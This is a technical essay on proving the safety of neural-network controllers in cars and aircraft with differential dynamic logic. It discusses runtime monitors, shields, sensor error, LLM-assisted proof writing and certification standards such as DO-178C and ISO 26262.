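For speeds of 10, 20 and 40, the textbook solution gives an average of 15. A plausible first model lets a player run the three phases and win if a proposed average covers the same distance. But the player can run every phase for zero time, which makes the distance zero, so every proposed average wins and the formula is always true. Comparing the model with the known solution exposed the error. Even the corrected model did not match the textbook, because the textbook had omitted the assumptions that the distance is not zero and that v₀ and v₁ + v₂ are positive.

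| Language model, with solved examples in the prompt | Problems passed, best of five attempts |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20% |

No model passed the six problems that make up the remaining 30% for o3, but the best answers may have been correct and too complex for the checker, so 30% is not an error rate. The 70% success rate is generous, because the evaluation used the known solution to pick the best of five attempts. An engineer with a new vehicle would have no such solution to choose with. The three language models are also old, and newer ones may do better.

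The 2026 study of hybrid games gave GPT-5 a different task, finding proofs for five difficult models that the researchers had written themselves. GPT-5 proved all five, with up to eight runs and $24 per model, while the existing automation in KeYmaera X proved none. An agent that received the full history of its failed attempts, instead of a summary, proved only two.

In those proofs, GPT-5 had to supply loop invariants as well as proof steps, and the kernel checks both. The kernel can't catch a wrong model or safety property, because these are part of the statement being proved. The study's second task, constructing control policies, allows only a partial check. The user describes the desired policy informally, and the tool proves that the resulting policy never loses and never gets stuck. It succeeded in four of the five cases, but someone still has to judge whether each policy matches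 the description.

Using proofs to select translations can make an unfaithful translation more likely to be chosen. Suppose a controller is unsafe, and a language model writes 100 formal versions of its safety claim, of which 95 are faithful and 5 are vacuous. The faithful versions are false, so a sound prover cannot prove any of them. A program that keeps only the versions the prover accepts will therefore keep only vacuous ones.

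### How much can further proofs settle?

Proofs can make it unnecessary for people to judge many intermediate specifications. Few readers could tell whether the network's condition in the crosswind example of Daggitt and colleagues describes safe driving, but they don't need to, because a theorem shows that meeting the condition keeps the car on the road. The same applies to an envelope's test and to an invariant. For the car on a line, people have to judge only the starting assumptions, the plant and the property p > 0, which they can test with the formulas in the table.

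However, each of these formulas is itself a specification, and someone has to think of it and interpret the result. Kabra and colleagues could automate their comparison only because they had the answers from a textbook. When the textbook and the formal model differed, a person had to decide that the textbook was incomplete. Some safety questions also go beyond the car's motion. Quesel and colleagues point out that with other, possibly malicious, vehicles on the road, defining safety means deciding who is to blame for an accident.

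Both arguments are sound, and they apply to different parts of the work. Proofs work well for detecting contradictions, blocked controllers and conditions that have no effect, and a team can rerun those checks whenever the model changes. People have to decide which harms matter and who is responsible for preventing them, and they can do this more reliably when the statement is three lines long.

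## Does the model match the physical system?

Even if the safety property is the right one, a dL proof covers a real car only as long as the car moves in a way that the hybrid program allows. This condition mattered when Prebet and colleagues applied a proof to neural networks that drive a simulated car on a highway. Their task was the 2025 ABZ conference case study, which came with a written specification, trained networks and a configuration for highway-env, an open-source driving simulator. The specification's definition of braking differed from the simulator's.

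### Two cars in one lane

The model has two cars in a single lane: the ego car, which the network drives, and another car that may brake or accelerate arbitrarily within its limits. Both have length L, and neither reverses nor exceeds a top speed V. The network makes a control decision at least once every T seconds, while the other car can change its acceleration at any moment. Let B be the hardest braking that either car can achieve and b the braking that the ego car can always achieve, with b ≤ B.

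In each round of the loop, the other car picks an acceleration, and then the ego car's controller runs. The program may skip the controller if it last ran less than T seconds ago, so the other car can act without the ego car reacting. The program then sets a car's acceleration to zero if the car is about to reverse or exceed V, and both cars move.

Suppose the ego car is behind. Its envelope ensures that it can stop in time even if the other car brakes as hard as possible. A car at speed v that brakes at rate b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. With x for the positions, e for the ego car and o for the other, the ego car may brake if the cars are at least L apart now and

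x_e + v_e²/2b + L < x_o + v_o²/2B.

Any other acceleration a may last for T seconds before the ego car starts to brake, so the envelope adds

(a/b + 1)(aT²/2 + Tv_e)

to the left-hand side. If gentle braking would stop the car within T seconds anyway, the envelope uses the actual stopping distance instead.

For example, let both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with b = 4, B = 5, L = 5 and T = 1. The other car can stop within 40 metres.

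| Ego car's action for the next second | Distance until it has stopped | Required distance between positions |
|---|---|---|
| brake at 4 m/s² | 50 m | more than 15 m |
| keep its speed | 70 m | more than 35 m |
| accelerate at 2 m/s² | 81.5 m | more than 46.5 m |

Apart from limits on the constants and the clock, the theorem is

`x_e + L ≤ x_o ∧ x_e + v_e²/2b + L < x_o + v_o²/2B → [model] x_e + L ≤ x_o`

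This is an infinite-horizon guarantee. The assumptions exclude starting states where a crash may already be unavoidable. In the invariant, the time left until the next decision replaces T. KeYmaera X checked the proof in about 15 seconds and 21,068 steps. Arithmetic took more than half of that time.

Prebet and colleagues also proved the case in which the ego car is ahead. To an observer travelling at the top speed V, both cars seem to move backwards, and accelerating to V looks like braking to a stop, so the same reasoning works with braking and acceleration swapped.

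### From one acceleration to three outputs

The envelope chooses an acceleration, but the network outputs three numbers, one each for "brake", "idle" and "accelerate". The largest number determines the action, and a tie goes to the slower option. Prebet and colleagues therefore wrote a second controller that picks any three numbers, computes the acceleration from them and applies the envelope's tests.

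They then proved that the system with this controller refines the original one, meaning it can reach only states the original can reach. The new controller writes to three variables that the old one never touches, so they compared the new system with a version of the original that first gives those variables arbitrary values. The original system's safety therefore carries over without a new proof about the cars' motion.

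Software outside the network turns the chosen action into an acceleration and resets the clock. Prebet and colleagues specified what this software must do and proved that, if it does so, the full condition on the network is equivalent to a simpler one about positions, speeds and the three outputs. In the example above, the network must select "brake" at a distance of 30 metres but may select "brake" or "idle" at 40. As in the VerSAILLE method, a network verifier must show that the simpler condition holds at every state in the invariant.

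### When "brake" speeds the car up

In the written specification, "brake" always slows the car unless it has already stopped. The supplied networks used a different set of actions, in which "brake" lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second and a simple low-level controller then adjusts the car's speed towards that target. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15 and the car speeds up.

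The theorem's safety argument relies on braking whenever no other action is safe, so the theorem does not apply to such a car. A shield that responded to danger with this action could cause the crash it was meant to prevent. Prebet and colleagues found the mismatch by examining the supplied networks and their configuration by hand.

They then trained new networks with another simulator option, in which the three actions set the acceleration directly. That option is easy to misconfigure too. It takes a lowest and a highest acceleration, and if a user supplies a list of actions instead, the simulator spaces the actions evenly between the first two entries. The list −5, 0, 5 would become −5, −2.5, 0, so the "accelerate" action would set the acceleration to zero.

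Even with the correct setting, the simulated car always braked at full strength, while the specification also allows weaker braking.

### What the counterexamples and crash counts measure

Prebet and colleagues checked two of their own networks with NCubeV, which lists every region of inputs where a network leaves the envelope.

| | Original network | Improved network |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in the check | 2 | 2 to 5 |
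| Ego car's braking in the check | may be weaker than the maximum | always 5 m/s² |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time to list all regions | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Crashes, front car drives normally | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes, front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The times are for listing all the regions, not just finding one. Prebet and colleagues also started the simulator from a representative input in each region and counted the runs that ended in a crash. With the original network, about 4% of these inputs led to a crash in normal traffic and 24% when the front car braked hard. These percentages are not crash rates for ordinary driving, because every run began in a state where the network was known to choose a forbidden action.

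Many counterexamples did not lead to crashes because the envelope allows for the worst thing the front car could do, which seldom happens in the simulator. The simulated drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which was developed to study traffic congestion, and they rarely brake suddenly. The network therefore had little chance to learn how to respond to sudden braking. It also trained with full-strength brakes, and probably from too narrow a range of starting states. Braking in time would have prevented all 538 crashes in normal traffic.

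For the improved network, Prebet and colleagues started 80% of the training runs inside the invariant. In each control round, every surrounding car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons to make it easier to verify. In 1,000 test runs with a front car that braked hard, the improved network never crashed and averaged a reward of 16.08. In the corresponding test, the original network crashed in 99.6% of runs and averaged 5.44.

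The improved network was named for its gain over the original, but the comparison is not quite fair. The original was tested with only the weakest braking that the specification allows, whereas the improved network could always brake at 5 metres per second squared. Some of the gain may have come from the stronger brakes.

Both networks crashed from states in which the theorem guarantees that braking is enough, although neither had crashed in its own simulations. The improved network's crash counts were higher, but this does not show that it was worse, because its check covered more cars and made different assumptions about braking. When there were more than two cars, the check also assumed that each car was faster than the one behind it.

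Some crashes seemed to contradict the theorem. Among the improved network's counterexamples, 181 runs in normal traffic and 40 with hard braking ended in a crash even when the ego car made an emergency stop. These crashes came from the simulator's use of Euler's method, which divides time into short steps and treats the speed as constant during each one. A car braking from 20 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared stops in exactly 40 metres. Using the speed at the start of each step gives 41 metres with ten steps per second and 40.1 with a hundred. When Prebet and colleagues used finer steps, the false crashes disappeared, but nearly all the crashes caused by the network remained.

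### Checking motion against the model

While a system runs, a model monitor can look for departures from the model. It compares two successive measurements and tests whether the plant could have produced the later one from the earlier one. For the car on a line, with p for the old position, p⁺ for the new one, v for the chosen speed and t⁺ for the elapsed time, the test is

p⁺ = p + t⁺·v ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T.

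Suppose the car starts at 2 metres and its controller sets a velocity of −3 metres per second. After half a second, the car should be at 0.5 metres. If it is at 0.3 instead, the monitor's check fails and a fallback can still stop the car before the wall. But if a steep slope has pushed the car to −5 metres per second, it is at −0.5 metres when the check fails and has already hit the wall.

A controller monitor avoids this problem because it rejects a decision before it takes effect. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves a recovery theorem for each kind of monitor. If a decision fails the controller monitor, replacing it with the fallback's decision preserves the invariant. The theorem for model monitors requires the fallback to take over from the state before the departure from the model began. As Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge,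 the fallback cannot return to that state once the sensors reveal the departure.

In their earlier article on ModelPlex, Mitsch and Platzer explain that a fallback can be provably safe if the real motion departs from the model by no more than a known amount. Without such a limit, the monitor still detects departures when it takes a measurement, but the fallback offers only "best-effort mitigation".

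The highway model gives a realistic example. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second when a car from the next lane cuts in 10 metres ahead of the ego car. The model doesn't allow the other car to jump to a new position, so the monitor's check fails at the next measurement. But even immediate braking needs a gap of more than 15 metres, so the cars collide if the other car then brakes as hard as it can.

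### How the monitor and the shield performed

A shield in the style of Justified Speculative Control restricts the network only when the last movement matched the model. In early experiments, the simulator deviated from the model so often that this rule would have turned the shield off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore replaced the model monitor with a weaker test, which checks whether the current state lies inside the invariant. They had to loosen even this test because the simulator sometimes produced speeds below zero or above V.

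The weaker test does not compare successive measurements, so it cannot detect whether the car moved as the model predicts. If the brakes were weaker than the model assumes, the test could keep passing until the car was too close to stop.

In 1,000 simulations of the original network, all started from states inside the invariant, the front car braked hard and the ego car had only its guaranteed braking.

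| Controller | Average reward | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 5.44 | 99.6% |
| Network with a monitor and a fallback | 16.47 | 0% |
| Network with a shield | 16.47 | 0% |

The shield chose "idle" in 6.3% of time steps, while the monitored controller never did, but this made no difference to the average reward. In normal traffic too, the shield prevented every crash and matched the best reward.

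Prebet and colleagues write that the monitor and the shield provably avoid these crashes. But the proof covers the dL model, and the simulator differed from that model in several ways, so the zeros in the table are test results. No crashes in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 0.3%. The monitor, a Python program that followed VeriPhy's approach, also lacked VeriPhy's proof about the compiled code.

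### Building error into the proof

If an engineer expects a departure and can bound it, she can include it in the model. Suppose wind or a slope changes the car's speed by up to D. In the plant, the true speed may then be anything from v − D to v + D. After s seconds the car is at p + s(v − D) or further from the wall, so the original proof works with v − D in place of v, and the test becomes

p + T(v − D) > 0.

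For p = 2, T = 0.5 and D = 1, v must exceed −3, compared with −4 without a disturbance. The original test would allow v = −3.5, but the disturbance could change v to −4.5 and take the car to −0.25.

Position error works similarly. If the sensor reads m and is off by at most E, the true position could be as low as m − E, so the controller has to use that value.

| Possible error | Test | At a reading of 2, v must exceed |
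|---|---|---|
| none | p + Tv > 0 | −4 |
| speed off by up to D = 1 | p + T(v − D) > 0 | −3 |
| position off by up to E = 0.2 | m − E + Tv > 0 | −3.6 |
| both | m − E + T(v − D) > 0 | −2.6 |

The fallback may also have to change. With a speed disturbance of up to 1, standing still passes the test only if p is greater than 0.5, because the wind could push a stationary car into the wall. Driving away at speed D always passes. With position error alone, standing still may fail the test when the car is near the wall. The engineer can then add a branch that always permits standing still, since a car that does not move cannot hit anything.

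Adding the disturbance to the model also makes the model monitor more tolerant. If a car at p = 2 chooses −2, the new monitor accepts any position between 0.5 and 1.5 after half a second, whereas the original accepts only a position of exactly 1. Real sensor readings almost never match a predicted value exactly, so a monitor without tolerances would fail nearly all the time.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) applies the same idea to robots among moving obstacles. The property is "passive safety": the robot is never moving when it touches an obstacle. If the robot has speed v, acceleration A, braking b and reaction time ε, and obstacles move at up to V, it may accelerate only if the distance to the nearest obstacle is more than

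v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)).

For a speed of 1 metre per second, A = b = 1, V = 1 and ε = 0.05, the formulas for the different kinds of error give these distances:

| What the robot does not know exactly | Required distance |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1.70 m |
| its position, to within 0.1 m | 1.80 m |
| its speed, to within 0.1 m/s | 1.92 m |
| its braking, which may be only half of b | 3.30 m |

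Uncertainty about the brakes increases the minimum distance by far the most, because the robot takes longer to stop and the obstacle keeps approaching in the meantime. A designer should use the formula rather than the paper's table of minimum distances, because the table's figure for the case without errors, 0.61 metres, is the one for stationary obstacles.

The error bounds are symbols in the theorems, so one proof covers every value. A user takes the values from a sensor's specification or from measurements. If a bound holds only with some probability, so does the guarantee. The model with speed error still relies on one exact measurement, because the robot may turn on the spot only if its true speed is zero. The paper justifies this by arguing that a robot should still be able to detect when it has stopped.

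### Sensors that drift

Sensor error also makes it harder to monitor the model, because the monitor can't measure the true state exactly. Before the system runs, Mitsch and Platzer require a proof that the controller is safe for all true values consistent with a reading. While it runs, the monitor checks that some possible true values near the two latest readings fit the model.

A monitor that compares each sensor reading only with the one before can miss a slow drift. Suppose a controller assumes that another aircraft flies at constant speed, and its sensor measures that speed to within 0.1. Two readings of the same speed can then differ by up to 0.2, so the monitor accepts readings of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.75. But the true speed was at most 0.60 at the first reading and at least 0.65 at the last, so the aircraft's speed changed.

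Mitsch and Platzer therefore add an estimator that carries the bounds forward from one reading to the next. After the reading of 0.50, the speed must lie between 0.40 and 0.60. The reading of 0.62 narrows this to between 0.52 and 0.60. No speed in that range could produce a reading of 0.75, so the monitor's check fails. They prove that this version also preserves the invariant, as long as the controller allows for all the remaining values.

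Both results assume that every sensor reading is within the sensor's specified error. A monitor can't always detect when this assumption is false. If a position sensor on the car always reads 1.5 metres too high, its readings change exactly as the model predicts, and the model monitor passes until the car hits the wall. Detecting a constant offset requires another source of information, such as a second sensor.

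### When a network supplies the measurement

When a car or aircraft steers by camera, a neural network usually estimates its position from each image, and a controller acts on the estimate. Proving a bound on the network's error would require a mathematical description of every image the camera might produce, in every kind of weather and light. Researchers normally estimate the bound from test images or assume one instead.

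A single bad estimate can cause a crash. Suppose the car on a line allows for a position error of 0.2, but its image network reports 2 metres when the true distance is 0.5. The test then permits a speed of −3.5, and the car hits the wall within 0.15 seconds.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) studies an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. The aircraft must stay less than 10 metres from the centreline.

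Lin and colleagues assume that the estimation error is always the worst possible within given bounds. They compute every state from which such errors can force the aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds. To choose the bounds, they recorded the network's errors on test images from the X-Plane flight simulator. The bounds could cover up to 99.68% of these errors before the starting state became unsafe.

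The 99.68% figure is the share of errors in the test set that fall within the assumed bounds, not the probability of taxiing safely. If every error stays within those bounds, the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds. About one test error in 310 fell outside them, and the analysis does not cover runs in which such an error occurs. A run with many images may be quite likely to include one, although a single large error need not take the aircraft off the runway. The test images came from a simulator, so they may not represent what a real camera would see.

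Lin and colleagues treat every estimate as the true state plus a bounded error, and say this loses no generality because the bounds can always be made large enough. That is mathematically true, but nobody knows in advance how large the bounds must be. In their example, raising the coverage from 99.68% to 99.7% was enough to make the controller unsafe, though they could restore safety at 99.7% by choosing different controller settings.

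Lin and colleagues' other example is a rover that drives among obstacles in the dark. They assume its position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction until it turns on its headlights, which resets the error to zero. A network steers the rover, and the verifier α,β-CROWN bounds the network's output for every position estimate within the assumed error. They use these bounds to compute how long the rover can safely drive without lights. For a conventional controller, they also simulate 10,000 random runs from each starting state. The simulations miss many unsafe states that the worst-case analysis finds.

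Another approach uses control barrier functions, which define a safe region and restrict actions near its edge. Lin and colleagues report that earlier versions needed a fixed bound on the estimation error, and that a suitable function might not exist if the bound was large. Work from 2025 removes the need to know the bound in advance, but Lin and colleagues note that these functions can still be hard to construct.

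The following table separates what the recent studies assume or estimate from what they establish, and includes two systems from earlier sections.

| System | Limit on the uncertainty | Where the limit comes from | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a crosswind, Daggitt and colleagues, 2026 | sensor error of at most 0.25, wind change of at most 1 | assumed | proved safe for unlimited time if the network meets its condition |
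| Adaptive shields, Feng and colleagues, 2025 | distribution of the sensor noise | assumed | proved limit on the probability of failure |
| Taxiing aircraft, Lin and colleagues, 2025 | error of the image network | estimated from simulator images | computed to be safe for 20 seconds |
| Rover in the dark, Lin and colleagues, 2025 | growth of the position error | assumed | computed to be safe for up to 5 seconds |

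Lin and colleagues obtained their two results by solving an equation numerically on a grid of states, and no proof kernel checked them. None of the three studies proves the limits on physical uncertainty it relies on.

### Can a proof tell us anything about a real car?

One can object that a proof only derives formulas from other formulas, so it can't establish anything about a physical machine. The developers of dL largely agree. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* points out that a proved theorem is "still a statement about the hybrid system" and applies to the real system only as far as the model is adequate.

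Mitsch and Platzer reply that testing depends on models too. A thousand safe test drives are evidence about the next drive only if the next drive is similar. Testers often leave this assumption about the world unstated, whereas assumptions in a dL model are written as formulas that a monitor can check. Bohrer and colleagues claim that with VeriPhy, the safety of the whole system depends only on whether the model of the environment is faithful, which monitors check while the system runs.

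The highway study gives this reply some support. Prebet and colleagues could compare the model's explicit assumption that braking reduces speed with the simulator and see that it was false. Crashes during emergency stops would have looked ordinary without the theorem, but they conflicted with it, so the researchers looked for an explanation and found the errors from Euler's method.

But Prebet and colleagues still had to decide which to trust when the model and the simulator disagreed. They treated the model as correct because it followed the written specification. They ask whether they should have built a different model, and point out that other projects may not have a written specification. They also had no data from a real car, so even perfect agreement between the model and the simulator would not have shown that either one describes real driving.

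Some assumptions are also hard to test before they matter. In the two-car example, the ego car is assumed to be able to brake at 4 metres per second squared. Suppose the road is icy and it can brake at only 2, while the car in front has better tyres and can still brake at 5. The ego car follows at 36 metres, where the envelope lets it keep its speed. As long as it does not brake hard, every measurement fits the model. Then the front car makes an emergency stop, and the ego car reacts one second later. After another second, the ego car has slowed by 2 metres per second instead of 4, and the model monitor's check fails. The ego car now needs 81 metres to stop but has only 32.

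The objection is correct, because no proof could have shown that this road was not icy. But the engineer can see from the theorem that she needs to know the weakest braking on the roads where the car will drive. She can measure that on a test track or estimate it from wheel slip during the trip, and both are far easier than testing every situation in which the car might have to stop.

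## What would a certifying authority need to be shown?

A program checks a proof certificate, and its answer depends only on the formula and the rules of the logic. Certification is a decision by an authority, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that an aircraft or a piece of equipment may enter service. The authority examines requirements, tests, development records and the tools the applicant used, so a proof can be only part of the evidence.

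### What aviation asks of a formal method

Airborne software normally follows the DO-178C standard. Its predecessor, DO-178B, mentioned formal methods only as an alternative. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) notes that applicants had to convince the authority by themselves that a proof should count. The supplement was published in December 2011 as DO-333. According to NASA's *DO-330 case studies*, applicants can now get credit for formal methods without justifying them as an alternative.

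Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, describe the draft that became DO-333. It sets three conditions:

- The notation has a precise, mathematically defined syntax and meaning.
- The applicant justifies the method's soundness.
- The applicant describes and justifies every assumption, such as limits on the range of the data.

dL meets the first condition, and Platzer's soundness proof is a good answer to the second. The third is harder. The cruise-control proof of Teuber and colleagues, for example, covers only gaps up to 100, so an applicant would have to show that the gap stays below 100 or that something else keeps the car safe when it does not.

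The draft also requires a review of whether each formal statement is a "conservative representation" of the informal requirement. Applicants must remove contradictions between formal statements before any other analysis, and must show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition. The checks for vacuous proofs, such as proving `⟨ctrl⟩ true`, cover part of this.

Testing remains mandatory however good the proofs are, and it is still the main way to verify the program that runs on the aircraft. Proofs can replace tests for some properties, such as the longest time a piece of code can take to run. An applicant who proves a property of source code must also show that the compiler preserved that property. VeriPhy shows this for a monitor by using a compiler that has been proved correct, but the usual software for running neural networks has no such proof.

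DO-178B takes a system's safety requirements as given and covers whether the software meets them. DO-178C keeps this division, so a dL theorem mostly belongs to the system-level evidence, which aviation covers in a separate standard, ARP4754B. For the car on a line, the theorem shows that the test p + Tv > 0 is enough to keep the car from the wall. DO-333 would apply to the claim that the network, or the monitor's code, meets this test.

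### Which tools need qualification

DO-330 sets out how to qualify a tool, which means showing that it can be relied on for a particular job. An applicant has to qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. How strict the qualification is depends on what a fault in the tool could do. The table gives the qualification levels for the most critical software, where level 1 is the strictest.

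| Use of the tool | Qualification level |
|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the airborne software | 1 |
| It verifies something, and the applicant also uses the result to drop other checks | 4 |
| It verifies something, and the applicant drops no other checks | 5 |

By this reasoning, a tactic or a language model that proposes proof steps needs no qualification, because the kernel checks every step. EASA (2026) takes the same view of AI-based tools in general, which may not need qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified. The KeYmaera X kernel would need qualification if nothing else rechecked its proofs. If the Isabelle checker rechecks the whole proof, the applicant could qualify that checker instead.

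A tool that generates a monitor falls into the strictest class because the monitor runs on the aircraft. To avoid having to qualify the tool, an applicant would want a separate program to check each monitor.

| Tool | Argument that the method is sound | Check on individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| KeYmaera X kernel | Platzer's proof on paper, and machine-checked proofs for similar checkers | the Isabelle checker, for the steps it supports |
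| Arithmetic solver | proofs that quantifier elimination works, some of them machine-checked | witnesses for some goals, or a second solver |
| Network verifier | for NCubeV, a proof on paper of its algorithm | Marabou's certificates for linear conditions; none for NCubeV |

Both DO-333 and DO-330 matter because a sound method can have a faulty implementation, as Redlog's contradictory answers showed. At level 5, an applicant can qualify a commercial tool by testing it against a description of what it must do, without seeing its source code. Mathematica's closed source therefore need not rule it out, but a few hundred test problems are much weaker evidence than a proved checker. Level 4 also requires evidence from the tool's development, and a research prototype such as NCubeV may have little of it.

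NASA has funded trial runs of tool qualification under DO-330. One of its *DO-330 case studies* covers soundness problems in three categories of formal tools, a simulated qualification of two tool sets, and ways to reduce the risk when several tools form a chain. A dL proof about a neural network depends on such a chain, because the kernel, the solver and the verifier must all be correct. The simulated qualifications involved a model checker and a static analysis tool. These raise some of the same questions as KeYmaera X, but they do not handle the differential equations that it does.

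### The equivalent rules for cars

In the European Union, an authority approves each type of vehicle, while in the United States manufacturers declare that their cars meet the federal standards. ISO 26262, the main industry standard for failures in a car's electronics, is separate from both systems. It requires developers to assess whether a fault in a tool could introduce an error or miss one, and how likely someone is to notice.

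| Could a fault introduce or miss an error? | Chance that someone notices | Tool confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| no | any | 1 |
| yes | high | 1 |
| yes | medium | 2 |
| yes | low | 3 |

A higher level requires more work, despite the name. Level 1 requires no qualification. At level 3, for the most critical functions, the standard recommends validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard over relying on experience with it.

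A solver would be at level 3 if it were the only check on the arithmetic in a dL proof, because nobody would notice a wrong "true". Running a second solver improves the chance of noticing, and a witness that a simple program can check might bring the solver down to level 1. Similarly, a network verifier would be at level 3 without certificates and might be at level 1 with them. These classifications are plausible, but the manufacturer has to justify them for each project.

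ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the safety standards for cars to AI. Its scope includes safety requirements, data quality, protective design measures and the evidence behind an assurance argument, which is a structured case that the vehicle is safe. A shield would count as a protective design measure. A proof could support one claim in the argument, such as "the network never chooses a forbidden speed", while a claim about sensor error would need measurements.

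### Where guidance on machine learning stands

Aviation bodies have been working on the problem since at least 2019, when SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee. One of the committee's concerns is that engineers normally trace each piece of source code to a requirement, but cannot do that for a network's weights. A proof that the whole network meets its requirement answers part of this concern, but does not explain why any particular weight is there.

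| Document | Status in October 2026 | Machine learning it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | published in March 2024 | supervised learning, and unsupervised learning for less critical uses; no learning in operation |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | comments closed on 12 August 2026 | adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
| EASA rule proposal NPA 2025-07 | published for comment in November 2025 | supervised and unsupervised learning; reinforcement learning to follow |
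| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | draft | supervised learning only, fixed before use, up to assurance level C |
| FAA roadmap | published in July 2024 | separates systems that stay fixed from those that keep learning |

EASA's concept papers are guidance. Its rule proposal responds to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add this general framework to the regulations for particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) describes Issue 03 as the last concept paper in its current plan.

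Issue 02 has the most specific comments on formal methods. In it, EASA calls them promising for showing that a network is robust in adverse conditions, but limited to "local evaluations", meaning small neighbourhoods around individual inputs. It suggests using them to find inputs that make the network fail and adding those inputs to the training data. Teuber and colleagues did much the same with their cruise-control network, but also proved the retrained network safe over almost the whole range of inputs. EASA's description therefore fits large image networks better than small controllers.

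Issue 02 also asks for a bound on how much worse a network may perform in operation than on its training data. One formula it gives is

gap < √((d·log(2N/d) + log(1/δ))/N)

where N is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the family of models, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With d = 1,000, a million examples and δ = 0.001, the gap could be almost 9 percentage points. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks. A proof over every state in the invariant needs no bound of this kind for the property it covers, though the network's other behaviour, such as comfort, still has to be tested.

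EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a project with Collins Aerospace that used formal methods to check a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The network estimated the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground, so it was not a controller. The report concludes that the tools still need to scale better.

SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, explains the draft's limits. Aviation ranks software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. An applicant cannot use the draft if the hazard analysis calls for level A or B. The presentation describes machine learning safety in terms of performance thresholds and accepted error, whereas a proof allows no exceptions. The committee planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target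 of 31 December 2026, with a study of reinforcement learning to follow by mid-2027.

These limits exclude most of the controllers described so far. Fulton and Platzer, Teuber and colleagues, and Prebet and colleagues all used reinforcement learning. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks learned from existing tables, which is supervised learning. But a wrong advisory could cause a collision, so a hazard analysis would probably put them above level C.

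A proof that a finished network has some property holds however the weights were produced, so one can object to excluding reinforcement learning when such a proof exists. But the draft standard is meant to give confidence in everything the network does, mainly through control of the data and the training, and a proof about avoiding one kind of collision cannot replace all of that.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires AI to be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. The FAA warns that a system that keeps learning may become less safe than it originally was, according to *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. An authority might have to decide whether Feng and colleagues' adaptive shields count as learning in operation, since the shields change a bound on the physics while the network stays fixed.

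A shield may be the easier route to approval. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses this kind of runtime protection among other methods, and recommends new AI-specific standards. The monitor and the fallback are ordinary software, so an applicant could develop them to level A and argue that the network needs only a lower level. The applicant would have to show that a fault in the network cannot disable the monitor, for example by overwriting its memory.

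It is unclear whether any authority has approved a product because of a dL proof or a proof about a neural controller. ACAS X is the closest case described here, but Jeannin and colleagues used their proof to find questionable advisories, which does not mean that the system's approval depended on it. Even conventional software projects were slow to adopt DO-333. Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, wrote that no avionics project had yet acknowledged using the supplement, more than five years after its publication. Moy, who works for a company that sells verification tools, blamed a lack of agreement on how to apply it.

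### An evidence package for the car on a line

Suppose an engineer wants approval for the one-dimensional car with T = 0.5 seconds, the network v = −ReLU(p − 0.1), and a starting position at most 100 metres from the wall. A reviewer could work through the following items.

| Item | Contents | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | "no part of the car touches the wall", and where the car will drive | a safety engineer and the authority |
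| Formal statement | the theorem, with p defined as the distance in metres from the front bumper to the wall | a reviewer who has not seen the requirement and lists what the formula permits |
| Checks on the statement | proofs that the assumptions are consistent and some speed is always permitted; altered versions that should fail | KeYmaera X; a person judges whether the checks are sufficient |
| Physical assumptions | measurements of reaction time, sensor error, disturbances and changes of speed | a test engineer on a track |
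| dL proof | the proof term and the version of KeYmaera X | the Isabelle checker, if it supports every step |
| Arithmetic | each goal, the solver and its version, and the identity T·(p + tv) = (T − t)·p + t·(p + Tv) | a second solver, or anyone who can multiply out brackets |
| Network proof | the network's file and hash, the query, the units and scaling, and Marabou's certificate | the Imandra checker; a person compares the query with the theorem |
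| Running code | a bound on rounding error, and the longest time a control cycle can take | a software engineer with a timing analysis tool |
| Tests | recordings of real drives, including drives with deliberate faults | the test team; the model monitor, applied to the recordings |
| Change record | the items to repeat after each change | whoever manages the versions |

Marabou works with ranges that include their endpoints, and at p = 0 the network outputs 0, which fails the test p + 0.5v > 0. A query whose range starts at 0 would therefore return a counterexample, although the car never reaches p = 0. The engineer can start the range at 1 centimetre and add a line of ordinary code that stops the car below that distance. The network never outputs a positive speed, so in the model the car also stays within 100 metres.

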